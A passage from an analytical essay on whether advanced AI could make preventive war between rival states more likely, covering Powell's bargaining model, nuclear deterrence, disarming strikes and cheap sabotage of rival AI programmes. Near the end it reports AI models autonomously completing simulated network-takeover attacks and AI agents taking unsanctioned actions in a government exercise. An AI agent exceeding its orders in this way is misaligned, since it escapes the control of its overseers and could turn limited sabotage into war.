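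The attack can then create a second commitment problem. The declining state believes, and says, that its rival would eventually have attacked it or forced concessions on it. The rival, which had no such plans in Weisiger's cases, takes this as a pretext and concludes that its enemy is aggressive by nature and will break any agreement. It therefore refuses to negotiate and may demand unconditional surrender.

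Weisiger tested this on 103 interstate wars since the Napoleonic period. He measured the coming shift in power by the change in the balance of capabilities over the ten years before the war, assuming that leaders expect current trends to continue or a temporary collapse to reverse. If one side went from twice as strong as the other to equally strong in that time, the measure would be 0.5. The median in his sample is 0.24.

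He uses his models to predict how wars differ between cases where this shift is small (the tenth percentile of the sample) and cases where it is large (the ninetieth), holding other conditions at typical values.

| Predicted outcome | Small shift before the war | Large shift before the war |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under two months | About six months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
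| Wars with over 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |

With the controls, the relationship holds for every version of the measure he tried. It points the same way without them but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Larger shifts also go with higher military spending, although he has spending data for only 30 wars.

Weisiger acknowledges that the measure is imperfect. It is low for the Crimean War, even though Britain feared that Russia would take Constantinople, because that hadn't happened and so couldn't affect the figures. It is high for the war between Vietnam and Cambodia, although he finds no clear evidence that either side feared decline.

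Selection could explain part of the pattern. Under Powell's condition, only a large shift can justify a very destructive war. Among the wars that took place, large shifts would then go with heavy losses even if the motive had no effect on how anyone fought. Weisiger's other results fit his own explanation better. Wars that followed large shifts were harder to settle and more likely to end in conquest, and their participants more often chose risky military strategies. Selection and the motive's effect on fighting may both contribute.

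If he is right, the destruction share in Powell's formula partly depends on the power shift itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a declining state expects a limited war that would destroy 5 per cent of the stake, but a war over a coming shift would in fact continue until it had destroyed 20 per cent. Powell's formula gives a tolerable shift of about 0.05 for the limited war and 0.25 for the longer one. A government facing a shift of 0.15 would therefore attack if it expected the limited war, but not if it foresaw the longer one. High costs restrain a government only if it anticipates them, and one that plans for a short preventive war is likely to underestimate them.

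### How fighting can remove its own cause

Most wars nevertheless stop before one side is helpless. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) report in *The Armed Peace* that 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. They see this as a gap in the theory. If peace was impossible before the war because one side could not trust the other's promises, the theory must also explain why the two can make peace later, when neither has become more trustworthy.

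They answer that fighting uses up what the two sides are fighting over. In their model, two states with limited resources dispute a prize. They can negotiate before every battle, and each battle uses up some of both states' resources and may cause one state to collapse. A state that attacks while the other is keeping the peace gains a temporary advantage, which represents the power shift. As the war consumes their resources, a victor has less to capture, so the temptation to attack by surprise shrinks. Eventually even a modest threat of further fighting outweighs it.

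In their numerical example, each state starts with 30 units of resources, the prize is worth 12, and each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources. Every battle has an 18 per cent chance of ending in one side's collapse. The states fight 12 battles and then settle, if both have survived. By then they have spent 24 units between them on a prize worth 12. If they then split the prize equally, each ends with 24 units, although either could have kept its original 30 by giving up the prize at the start. Neither made a mistake, because past losses could not be recovered and each new battle was worth the risk when it came. With 35 units each, they would fight five more battles before settling, so greater wealth makes the war longer.

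The model implies only about a 9 per cent chance that both states survive the 12 battles before the settlement, so in this example the war usually ends with a collapse. At the start of the war, the two sides' expected loss is about 14 per cent of their combined wealth, allowing for early collapses. If they reach the settlement, they will have lost a third of that wealth.

The model may also explain less about long-term decline than about surprise attack. The paper suggests that the result extends to other kinds of power shift because the underlying commitment problem is the same. But a war could wear down both armies without affecting the population growth or industrial expansion behind a state's rise. The declining state would then have as much reason to fear the future as before, a situation closer to the wars Weisiger describes.

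Leventoğlu and Slantchev's most troubling result is that the threat of a ruinous war can fail to deter an attack. In the first five rounds of their example, even a believable threat to fight until one side is exhausted would not prevent war. From the sixth round on, a believable threat would prevent it, but neither state believes the threat because both know they will want to settle as soon as they can, in the thirteenth round. A state that attacks by surprise in the seventh round therefore risks only a few more battles. Only the losses it expects before the next chance of peace deter it, and these may be far smaller than the damage the two sides are able to do.

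## Would war between post-AGI states be ruinous?

Two states with large nuclear arsenals can already destroy most of what they might fight over. If every war between them destroyed more than half of the stake, then under Powell's formula no shift in power would make either of them attack. This would hold for post-AGI states only if their nuclear forces could still survive a surprise attack and their governments thought war was likely to bring retaliation.

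### Contests in taking risks

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, that nuclear weapons changed war mainly by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. He expects this to remain true with AGI. Before 1945, a country like North Korea, with 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today nobody can safely invade it. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make North Korea give up its own.

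Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. The two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The outcome depends at least as much on each side's resolve as on its strength. Swarms of AGI-run drones would help a state win a war without nuclear weapons, but they would be much less help in overthrowing a nuclear-armed government, which will bid very high to survive.

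If he is right, nuclear weapons make a war more destructive and also limit how much a lead in AI can change the odds of winning. Nuclear weapons give less protection to minor stakes. Fearon thinks the first states to use AGI on the battlefield may be able to seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, depending on how much each side cares about it.

### What a disarming strike would take

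To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or intercept almost every warhead. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons stores at almost the same time. Fearon points out that such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, which nobody can rehearse against the real target. An AGI system might plan the attack better than any general staff, but it would have no test data for estimating the chance of success.

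Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces for an attacker to find and destroy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the obstacles in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies rely on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. The attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker cannot risk missing any.

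Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the ten attempts succeed or fail independently, the attacker gets all of them only 60 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent for each submarine, at least one escapes about 10 per cent of the time. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a single countermeasure that the attacker hadn't discovered could save the whole fleet.

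Many countermeasures are cheap. Crews can hide mobile launchers under netting or in tunnels, build decoys, and move at night or under cloud. Commanders can choose routes by tossing a coin, so that no intelligence service can predict them. If submarines ever became easy to detect in the oceans, Fearon notes, the nuclear powers could move them into lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of an enemy navy.

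An attacker might instead try to cut the weapons off from the leaders who would order their use. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted cyberattacks the most plausible way to do this, and also the hardest to assess. He expects them to delay retaliation more than prevent it. The attacker could not test its malware on the real networks without seeming to start a war, and defenders can physically isolate those networks from all others. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone.

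Missile defence has to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them, all in under half an hour. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one system under discussion in the United States at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Fearon suggests that states facing a near-perfect shield would instead smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country or send them into its ports on undersea drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. According to *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), experts do not expect Russia's ability to retaliate to collapse soon, despite the growth of American missile defences.

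### The limits of more data

Finding hidden forces means combining readings from many kinds of sensors. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist disputes the plausible view that AI should excel at this. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, sets out Geist's two reasons.

One reason is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which readings to ignore, and more readings can't supply it, since they may be false too. The other reason, from computer science, is that any set of readings fits many possible arrangements of the enemy's forces. Extra data rule some of these out, but the computing time needed to work out which ones can grow faster than any likely increase in computing power. An attacker needs the answer before the launchers move.

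Lin points out that the result about computing time holds only for the worst case. Typical cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer often takes far less computation than an exact one. An approximate answer may be enough for an ordinary battle, but it is much less useful to a state that must find every submarine, unless its missile defences can intercept the missiles from any it misses.

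Defenders can use AI too. An Insight Turkey review of the book describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would combine faked images, false signals and radar deception to mislead an enemy's sensors. Lin adds that a defender can test such tricks against its own forces, whereas the attacker has to guess what it will meet. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface, but Russia and China still put nuclear missiles on trucks.

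### The case against secure retaliation

Past disappointments are weak evidence if research is about to speed up. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

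Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration rather than a prediction, but it shows how quickly a forecast in calendar years could go out of date. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. At ten times the usual speed, 20 years of research would take two. The same acceleration could also give the defender quieter submarines and better decoys, if it had comparable AI.

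The most detailed argument that it would not be ruinous comes from *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the newsletter AI Frontiers by Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale argues that secure retaliation has depended on missiles costing less than the defences against them. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. He thinks AI could reverse this by automating most of the engineering, and might reduce the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to search for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that can detect objects up to 200 metres underwater in clear weather, undersea drones to follow the submarines that the satellites find,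 and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives a longer version of the argument. In its scenario, the attacker strikes in peacetime, when the positions of only a handful of submarines at sea are unknown. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while Pimpale thinks the other side's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the situation and order a counterstrike. Missile defence would then have to stop only the weapons that survived.

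Pimpale's figures don't quite support the reversal. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold reduction would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the retaliating side could still add cheap decoys. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend about half to two thirds of their budgets on research and administration. If AI made all of that free, costs would still be a third to a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, where he also expects large reductions because testing and design make up so much of their price.

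Fearon's conclusion holds only if the weaker state notices the danger and responds in time, and Pimpale's only if one state has cheap automated engineering for years while its rival has none. Much therefore depends on what a rival can see. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be hard to miss, and would give other states time to respond. But Winter-Levy notes that a sudden improvement in how a state analyses data it already collects might be invisible from outside. Combined with a very rapid advance in AI, this could leave a rival vulnerable for a time without knowing it.

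Something similar has happened before, on a smaller scale. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly realise, though never well enough for a disarming strike. It could do this partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

### When part of a deterrent is lost

AI is more likely to weaken a state's ability to retaliate than to eliminate it. Strategists disagree about how much that would matter. Winter-Levy says most academics think a state gains very little from being able to destroy 90 per cent of its rival's weapons, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. The other view, which has long guided American policy, is that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that being able to limit damage makes a state's threats more believable.

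Fearon thinks that even a leader who believed the odds had improved would be unlikely to launch a planned attack. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other may strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how such a crisis could arise without any leader wanting war. As it becomes easier to destroy nuclear weapons on the ground, every nuclear power has to assume its own are less safe, so it keeps them closer to launch and takes ambiguous warnings more seriously. Horowitz (2026) expects states that doubt they could retaliate to be more willing to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

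Repairing a deterrent carries risks. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and officers with authority to fire without orders from the capital may misuse it. A state that launched nuclear-powered cruise missiles early in a crisis to protect them might appear to be preparing an attack. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

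For preventive war, the most serious effect is on the bargain after the shift. Powell's formula uses the same destruction share for a war now and a war later. If AI allows the rising state to escape retaliation, a later war would destroy much less, and the declining state would lose the threat that gives it bargaining power once its odds have worsened. For patient states, with B keeping the peace surplus as before, the condition for war becomes

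(1 − p)(1 − d₁) > 1 − p′(1 − d₂),

where p and p′ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and d₁ and d₂ are the shares that a war would destroy before and after it. This version is an extension of Powell's model, not a result he states.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A's chance of winning a war against state B is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and that a war today would destroy half the stake. B can get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the stake by fighting now. If a later war would also destroy half, A can insist on only 0.45, which leaves B with 0.55, so B does far better by waiting. But if A's new defences would cut the destruction to a tenth, A can insist on 0.81 and leave B with 0.19. B then attacks now, even though this war destroys half the stake. With these odds, B attacks whenever the later war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of the stake.

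The prospect of a ruinous war today is not enough to keep the peace if one side expects to be able to fight later with little damage to itself. Missile defences can provoke an attack while they are still under construction, so a state might do better to leave itself open to retaliation than to build them.

### What other weapons would add

AGI could also give states new ways to cause mass death, and researchers worry most about engineered pathogens. Fearon is somewhat more afraid of individuals and small groups using them than of governments, because governments must expect retaliation in kind and have to keep their own people from getting sick. He doubts that anyone could easily design a pathogen to attack only one population, because people's genes and immune systems vary so much. But a state that could vaccinate its own citizens in advance would have less reason to hold back, and the advances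 in biology that produced the weapon might also produce the vaccine. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve both the weapons and the means of detecting and responding to them.

Cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure could also do great damage, particularly to a state whose economy runs on data centres. AI helps both sides here too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that a system that finds software flaws faster for defenders may do the same for attackers. Fearon thinks that if two rivals could penetrate each other's military networks about equally well, each would be less sure that its own operations would work, which might make both slightly more cautious.

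Mass-produced autonomous weapons could make war more destructive where it is fought while making it seem less harmful to the government that starts it. Some national security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues feared that AI would make war less politically damaging for governments and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers has fewer military deaths to justify to its public. Its estimate of the destruction share could then be too low if the war spread to its own cities.

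Pathogens and cyberweapons add little to the worst case in a war between two states that can already destroy each other. They would matter more in wars involving states without nuclear weapons. They could also preserve mutual vulnerability if nuclear deterrence failed, because a state trying to disarm its rival completely would have to eliminate the rival's pathogens and cyberweapons as well as its missiles.

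### Deaths and famine

Estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill differ by a factor of more than 10,000, mainly because they describe different wars. The lowest estimates are for a one-sided attack on nuclear forces. Cold War missiles were inaccurate, so planners used large warheads and expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Pimpale cites 2017 work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which found that missiles had become far more precise and might eventually land within metres of their targets. Very small warheads would then be enough, and the death toll might fall to tens of thousands, provided that hardly any fallout spread and nobody retaliated.

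Wars in which cities burn are at the high end of destructiveness. In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* how soot from the fires would reduce harvests by blocking sunlight. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The explosions kill 27 million people, and about 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In their largest case, the United States and Russia use 4,400 much bigger weapons. The explosions kill 360 million people, and famine kills more than 5 billion. The famine figures assume that international trade in food stops.

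Estimates of how much a nuclear war would cool the climate depend heavily on how much soot rises high enough to stay in the air for years. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated an exchange of 100 nuclear weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate much. Robock and others replied that the team had modelled an area with too little flammable material. The deaths from the explosions are less uncertain, and in a large war they alone would be ruinous.

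Most of the victims of a global famine would live in countries that had no part in the war. The United States and Russia together have fewer than half a billion people, so in the largest case at least nine in ten of the dead would be from other countries. The destruction share in Powell's formula counts only the two states' own losses. A war could therefore kill most of humanity and still have a destruction share well below 1, if one of the two governments expected to recover and cared little about anyone else.

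Deaths are an imperfect guide to the destruction share, because a state whose machines do most of the work might lose much of its population and still keep more of its output than a state could today. If a strike set enough cities on fire, the smoke would cause the attacker's harvests to fail along with the victim's, even if the attacker escaped retaliation. Attacking remote silos with small warheads would carry much less of this risk.

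### Possible ruin and expected ruin

These figures describe what could happen if a war went nuclear, or did so on a certain scale. A government deciding whether to attack also has to consider how likely that is. Powell's formula treats the share destroyed as known, but the average share can be used instead if both states care only about averages and escalation is equally likely whoever is winning. The table applies the formula this way to a war that destroys 90 per cent of the stake if it escalates and nothing if it doesn't. The chances of escalation are invented.

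| Chance that the war escalates | Average share destroyed (d) | Tolerable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 37% | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If war carried a one in ten chance of escalating and destroying nearly everything at stake, peace could survive power shifts of only up to about 0.10. If fighting that did not escalate destroyed a further 5 per cent of the stake, the limit would rise to 0.16. Both limits would halve if the two states shared the peace surplus equally. Ruling out preventive war between equally powerful states would require at least a 37 per cent chance of escalation.

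The attacker that was 99 per cent sure of sinking each of ten submarines also faced a risk of about one in ten. Under this formula, that risk would not deter it if it expected its position to worsen by more than 0.10. Fearon's argument that nobody could be certain of a disarming strike is persuasive, but by itself it doesn't show that nobody would attempt one.

The same risk matters much more in a quarrel over something small. Suppose two states dispute a province worth a twentieth of what each would lose in a nuclear war. Even a 3 per cent chance of nuclear war would then cost each of them, on average, 60 per cent of the province's value. Their combined costs would exceed the province's value, so in the version of Powell's model where each side bears its own costs, no shift in power could lead either to attack. Escalation is presumably less likely in a small war, which weakens the effect.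 But the danger of nuclear ruin does least to deter a preventive war when a state believes its whole future is at stake, as a government might if a rival were about to gain overwhelming power through AI.

### Would leaders accept the gamble?

Few people would accept a one in ten chance of losing their country for a slightly better average outcome. If governments feel the same, the table understates how well nuclear weapons prevent war. For a 10 per cent chance of escalation to rule out preventive war between equals, a government would have to weigh it as heavily as the formula weighs a 37 per cent chance, nearly four times the actual probability.

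That does not seem far-fetched. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if advisers told him that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not be sure enough to launch hundreds of warheads. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but can only guess what life would be like after another state won the race to AGI. The vaguer danger may influence them less. American restraint before the first Soviet nuclear test is weaker evidence, because Winter-Levy attributes it partly to public opinion, as Brodie does, and partly to reluctance to start another war.

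By contrast, planners who favor limiting damage don't treat every nuclear war as an infinite loss. They think losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and they weigh the cities lost against what they hope to gain, much as in the formula.

Research that Levy cites suggests that leaders gamble more readily when they face losses. If so, a rising state deciding whether to exploit a lead in AI would be more cautious than the table implies, and a declining state that felt cornered would be less cautious than it implies. The declining state's leaders may decide that ten years of peace on a rival's terms would ruin their country anyway, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. A chance of nuclear war might then look no worse to them than waiting.

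## Could advanced AI make a preventive attack cheap and precise?

A government that fears a rival's rise but won't risk nuclear war could try a preventive strike, such as sabotaging the rival's computers, bombing its data centres or killing the people who run its AI programme. If such an attack used few resources and stayed small, it would avoid most of the destruction that deters war in Powell's formula. But Powell also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. A preventive strike leaves the rival in place, with most of its knowledge and a new grievance, so the attacker usually gains only time.

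### The value of a delay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A's chance of winning a war will rise by 0.3 from the next period on, and that each state's share of the stake always matches its chance of winning. B then loses 0.3 in every future period. If the discount factor δ is 0.95, the whole stake is worth 20. A strike that delays the shift by three periods saves B 0.3 in each of them, which is worth 0.3 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86) = 0.81 today, or about 4 per cent of the stake.

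For a delay of n periods, B's gain as a share of the stake is

Δδ(1 − δⁿ).

The table applies this formula, which extends Powell's model and isn't in his paper, to the same example.

| Length of the delay | Value to B, as a share of the stake |
|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.4% |
| 3 periods | 4.1% |
| 5 periods | 6.4% |
| 10 periods | 11.4% |
| Forever | 28.5% |

Stopping the shift forever would be worth seven times as much to B as delaying it for three periods. The gap widens as states become more patient, because three periods are then a smaller part of the future they care about. With δ at 0.99, the three-period delay is worth less than 1 per cent of the stake.

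The delay is worth far more if B can use it to catch up. If B caught up enough in those three periods that A's chance of winning later rose by only 0.1, the strike would be worth about 20 per cent of the stake. B might also hope to negotiate in the meantime, although A may be unwilling to bargain with a state that has just attacked it.

A could try to pay B not to strike. If the strike were free and certain to work, B would want at least 0.81 in compensation. Between evenly matched states, A's share of the present period's yield is only 0.5, so A would have to borrow the rest or promise to pay it later. B has no more reason to trust that promise than any other promise A makes about what it will do after its rise.

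Any risk of a general war reduces B's expected gain from a strike. Suppose B would lose the equivalent of 40 per cent of the stake in such a war. A 10 per cent chance of starting one would then cancel the value of a three-period delay, even if the strike were certain to work and B lost nothing in carrying it out. If the strike had an even chance of working, a 5 per cent chance of war would be enough.

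### Ukraine and Iran in June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases inside Russia, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Its security service had spent about 18 months preparing the operation, smuggling 117 small drones into Russia and hiding them in lorries that drivers parked near the bases. The service said that AI software took over when a drone lost contact with its pilot. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed half of them.

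Even on the lower figure, cheap drones destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds. The hard part was getting the drones close to their targets, which took a year and a half of secret work in enemy territory. Better software would not have made that work much easier.

Russia fired large numbers of missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities in the following days. It had been bombing those cities for more than three years, so it is hard to say how much of this was retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, although some of the bombers could carry them and Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that disrupt the country's nuclear forces.

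Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The campaign was precise but expensive, since it required large air forces and years of intelligence work. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. Around 30 people died in Israel and, by the Iranian government's count, more than 1,000 in Iran. Iran also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and killed nobody there.

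American military intelligence estimated the delay at a few months in a leaked early assessment, and the Pentagon later estimated it at one to two years. If each period in the example above is a year, a delay of one to two years would be worth 1.4 to 2.8 per cent of the stake. The bombs wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, but international inspectors could no longer verify where about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

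Both campaigns were easier to risk than a peacetime attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme would be. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so its attack did not risk starting a war. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Sabotage by computer

A cyberattack needs no aircraft or lorries, and AI is quickly reducing the human skill it takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

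Mythos Preview did better in a later round of tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Such systems run machinery such as pumps and turbines, so this result matters more for sabotage than taking over an office network.

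In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one. These results date from spring 2026, and newer models probably do better.

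The simulations leave out much of what makes real sabotage hard. Help Net Security notes that the model starts with a foothold inside the network, which a real attacker must first gain. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* adds that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring.

Failure also has no consequences in a simulation. A model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders, who could fix the vulnerability and start looking for the attacker.

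Taking over an AI programme's network would not by itself set the programme back by years, because its developers could restore their software from copies. To cause a longer delay, the attacker would have to damage equipment or quietly corrupt the research so that the developers no longer knew which results to trust. Tests that end when a model controls a network don't measure how much damage an attack would do or how long repairs would take.

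An attacker that delegates sabotage to AI also risks the AI going beyond its orders. AISI reported that AI agents took unsanctioned actions during an exercise that tested seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. If agents did the same inside a foreign power grid, the victim's government might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war.

### Data centres, chips and copies

Bombing a data centre would destroy costly equipment, but the victim would know at once that somebody had attacked it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the two countries at the forefront of AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. An attacker would risk nuclear retaliation to destroy equipment its rival was already replacing.

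Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country doubles its computing power every year. An attacker destroys 90 per cent of it but leaves the chip factories alone, and the country goes on building as planned. It would regain its original computing power in about 11 months. If it had been two years away from a goal that required four times that much, it would reach the goal only three and a half months late, because it had not yet built most of the computers it needed when the attack came.

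The victim can also use what survives more intensively. Suppose its leading AI project had 30 per cent of the country's computing power before an attack destroyed half of the total. If the government then took over 90 per cent of the surviving chips and gave them to this project, the project would have 45 per cent of the original total. That is 50 per cent more than it had before, so the attack would have sped up the project it was meant to stop.

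To cause a longer delay, the attacker could keep bombing new data centres as they opened, but this would be hard to distinguish from war. It could also attack the factories that make the chips. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so this would involve a third party and might cut off the attacker's own supply. Attacking the factories would work best before the rival had installed the chips it needed, but that is also when there would be the least evidence that the rival was close to AGI.

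Cutting off a data centre's electricity would leave the chips intact, so the delay would last only as long as the repairs. If the site shared its power supply with a city, the blackout would also harm civilians, and the victim would be more likely to retaliate heavily.

Bombing achieves even less once a developer has finished training a model. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, are data that the developer can copy and store in many places. Destroying the data centre used for training reduces how many copies of the model can run at once, but each copy is as capable as before. An attacker that waits for proof that its rival has AGI may therefore be too late to take it away.

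Developers can shorten the delay further by spreading their training over many smaller sites, which gives an attacker more targets to hit, and by finding algorithms that need less computing power. If such measures cut the delay from three years to one, the strike in the earlier example would be worth 1.4 per cent of the stake instead of 4.1. Some measures would also help in peacetime, since data centres can fail without being attacked.

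Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient to deter attacks on it, an approach inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mueller also discusses the drawbacks of such defences in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Duplicating and guarding facilities is expensive and can slow the programme it protects. Private companies own most of the US industry and may refuse to pay unless they see the need. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can attack whatever remains exposed.

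### Killing leaders and researchers

In June 2025 Israel also killed senior Iranian commanders and more than a dozen nuclear scientists. Small drones make such killings cheaper, and AI could help an attacker work out where targets live and travel. Mueller thinks attackers might target people throughout the AI industry, from researchers to investors, with violence or coercion.

Killing scientists delays a programme only if nobody else can do their work. In a post-AGI state, AI systems would do most of the research, so killing the people who supervise them would destroy little of the programme's knowledge.

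Killing the rival's head of government would be a gamble, because the attacker can't know how the successor will act. A more cautious successor might slow the programme down, but a vengeful one might speed it up. The surviving leaders would also decide how to retaliate, and they might expect to be killed next.

### Would the attack stay small?

Mueller thinks the victim's response will depend on how destructive and outrageous the attack is and on whether the victim can identify the attacker. No state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but one might hope to hide a cyberattack or sabotage. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a government that expects to remain undetected. An attack small enough to hide, however, will often do less damage and so delay the victim's AI program less.

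Cheap attacks are a problem even for a well-defended state. Good defences deter an attacker by making failure likely, but Mueller notes that this works only if the attempt is expensive. When an attempt costs almost nothing, a government has little reason not to try, however poor the odds. Cyberattacks come closest to being that cheap.

Nuclear weapons probably discourage large attacks. Mueller argues that an enemy could not cripple America's AI industry with a few strikes that killed hardly anyone, and a larger attack might bring nuclear retaliation. Below some level of violence an attacker would have little reason to fear a nuclear response, but neither side is likely to know that level in advance. If the victim announces exactly what it will retaliate against, the attacker can safely do anything just short of that, whereas a vaguer threat might have deterred some of those lesser attacks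 too.

A threat to retaliate in kind may not deter a preventive attack. A state that is losing the race to AGI might accept damage to its own AI programme if it could damage the leader's more, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse than the attack it wants to deter. If carrying out that threat would also hurt the leader, its rival may doubt that the leader would do it.

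A government can make its threats more believable by committing itself in public, so that backing down would embarrass it, or by placing its data centres near towns, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. The second method deters by putting civilians at risk. Automating retaliation would remove the doubt about whether leaders would go through with it, but they would lose the chance to notice that they had blamed the wrong country.

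The risks add up if the attacker has to strike repeatedly. If each strike delayed the rival by three years, the attacker would need seven strikes to hold it back for 21 years. If each had a 10 per cent chance of starting a general war, the chance of at least one general war would be 52 per cent. Later strikes would probably also cause shorter delays, because the rival would have dispersed and hidden more of its equipment after each attack.

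Rivals might also cooperate instead of attacking each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games to predict each side's most likely moves. It then adds dangers that grow over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that does not do what its makers intend, and suggests that these could create conditions for cooperation.

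### When would leaders choose to attack?

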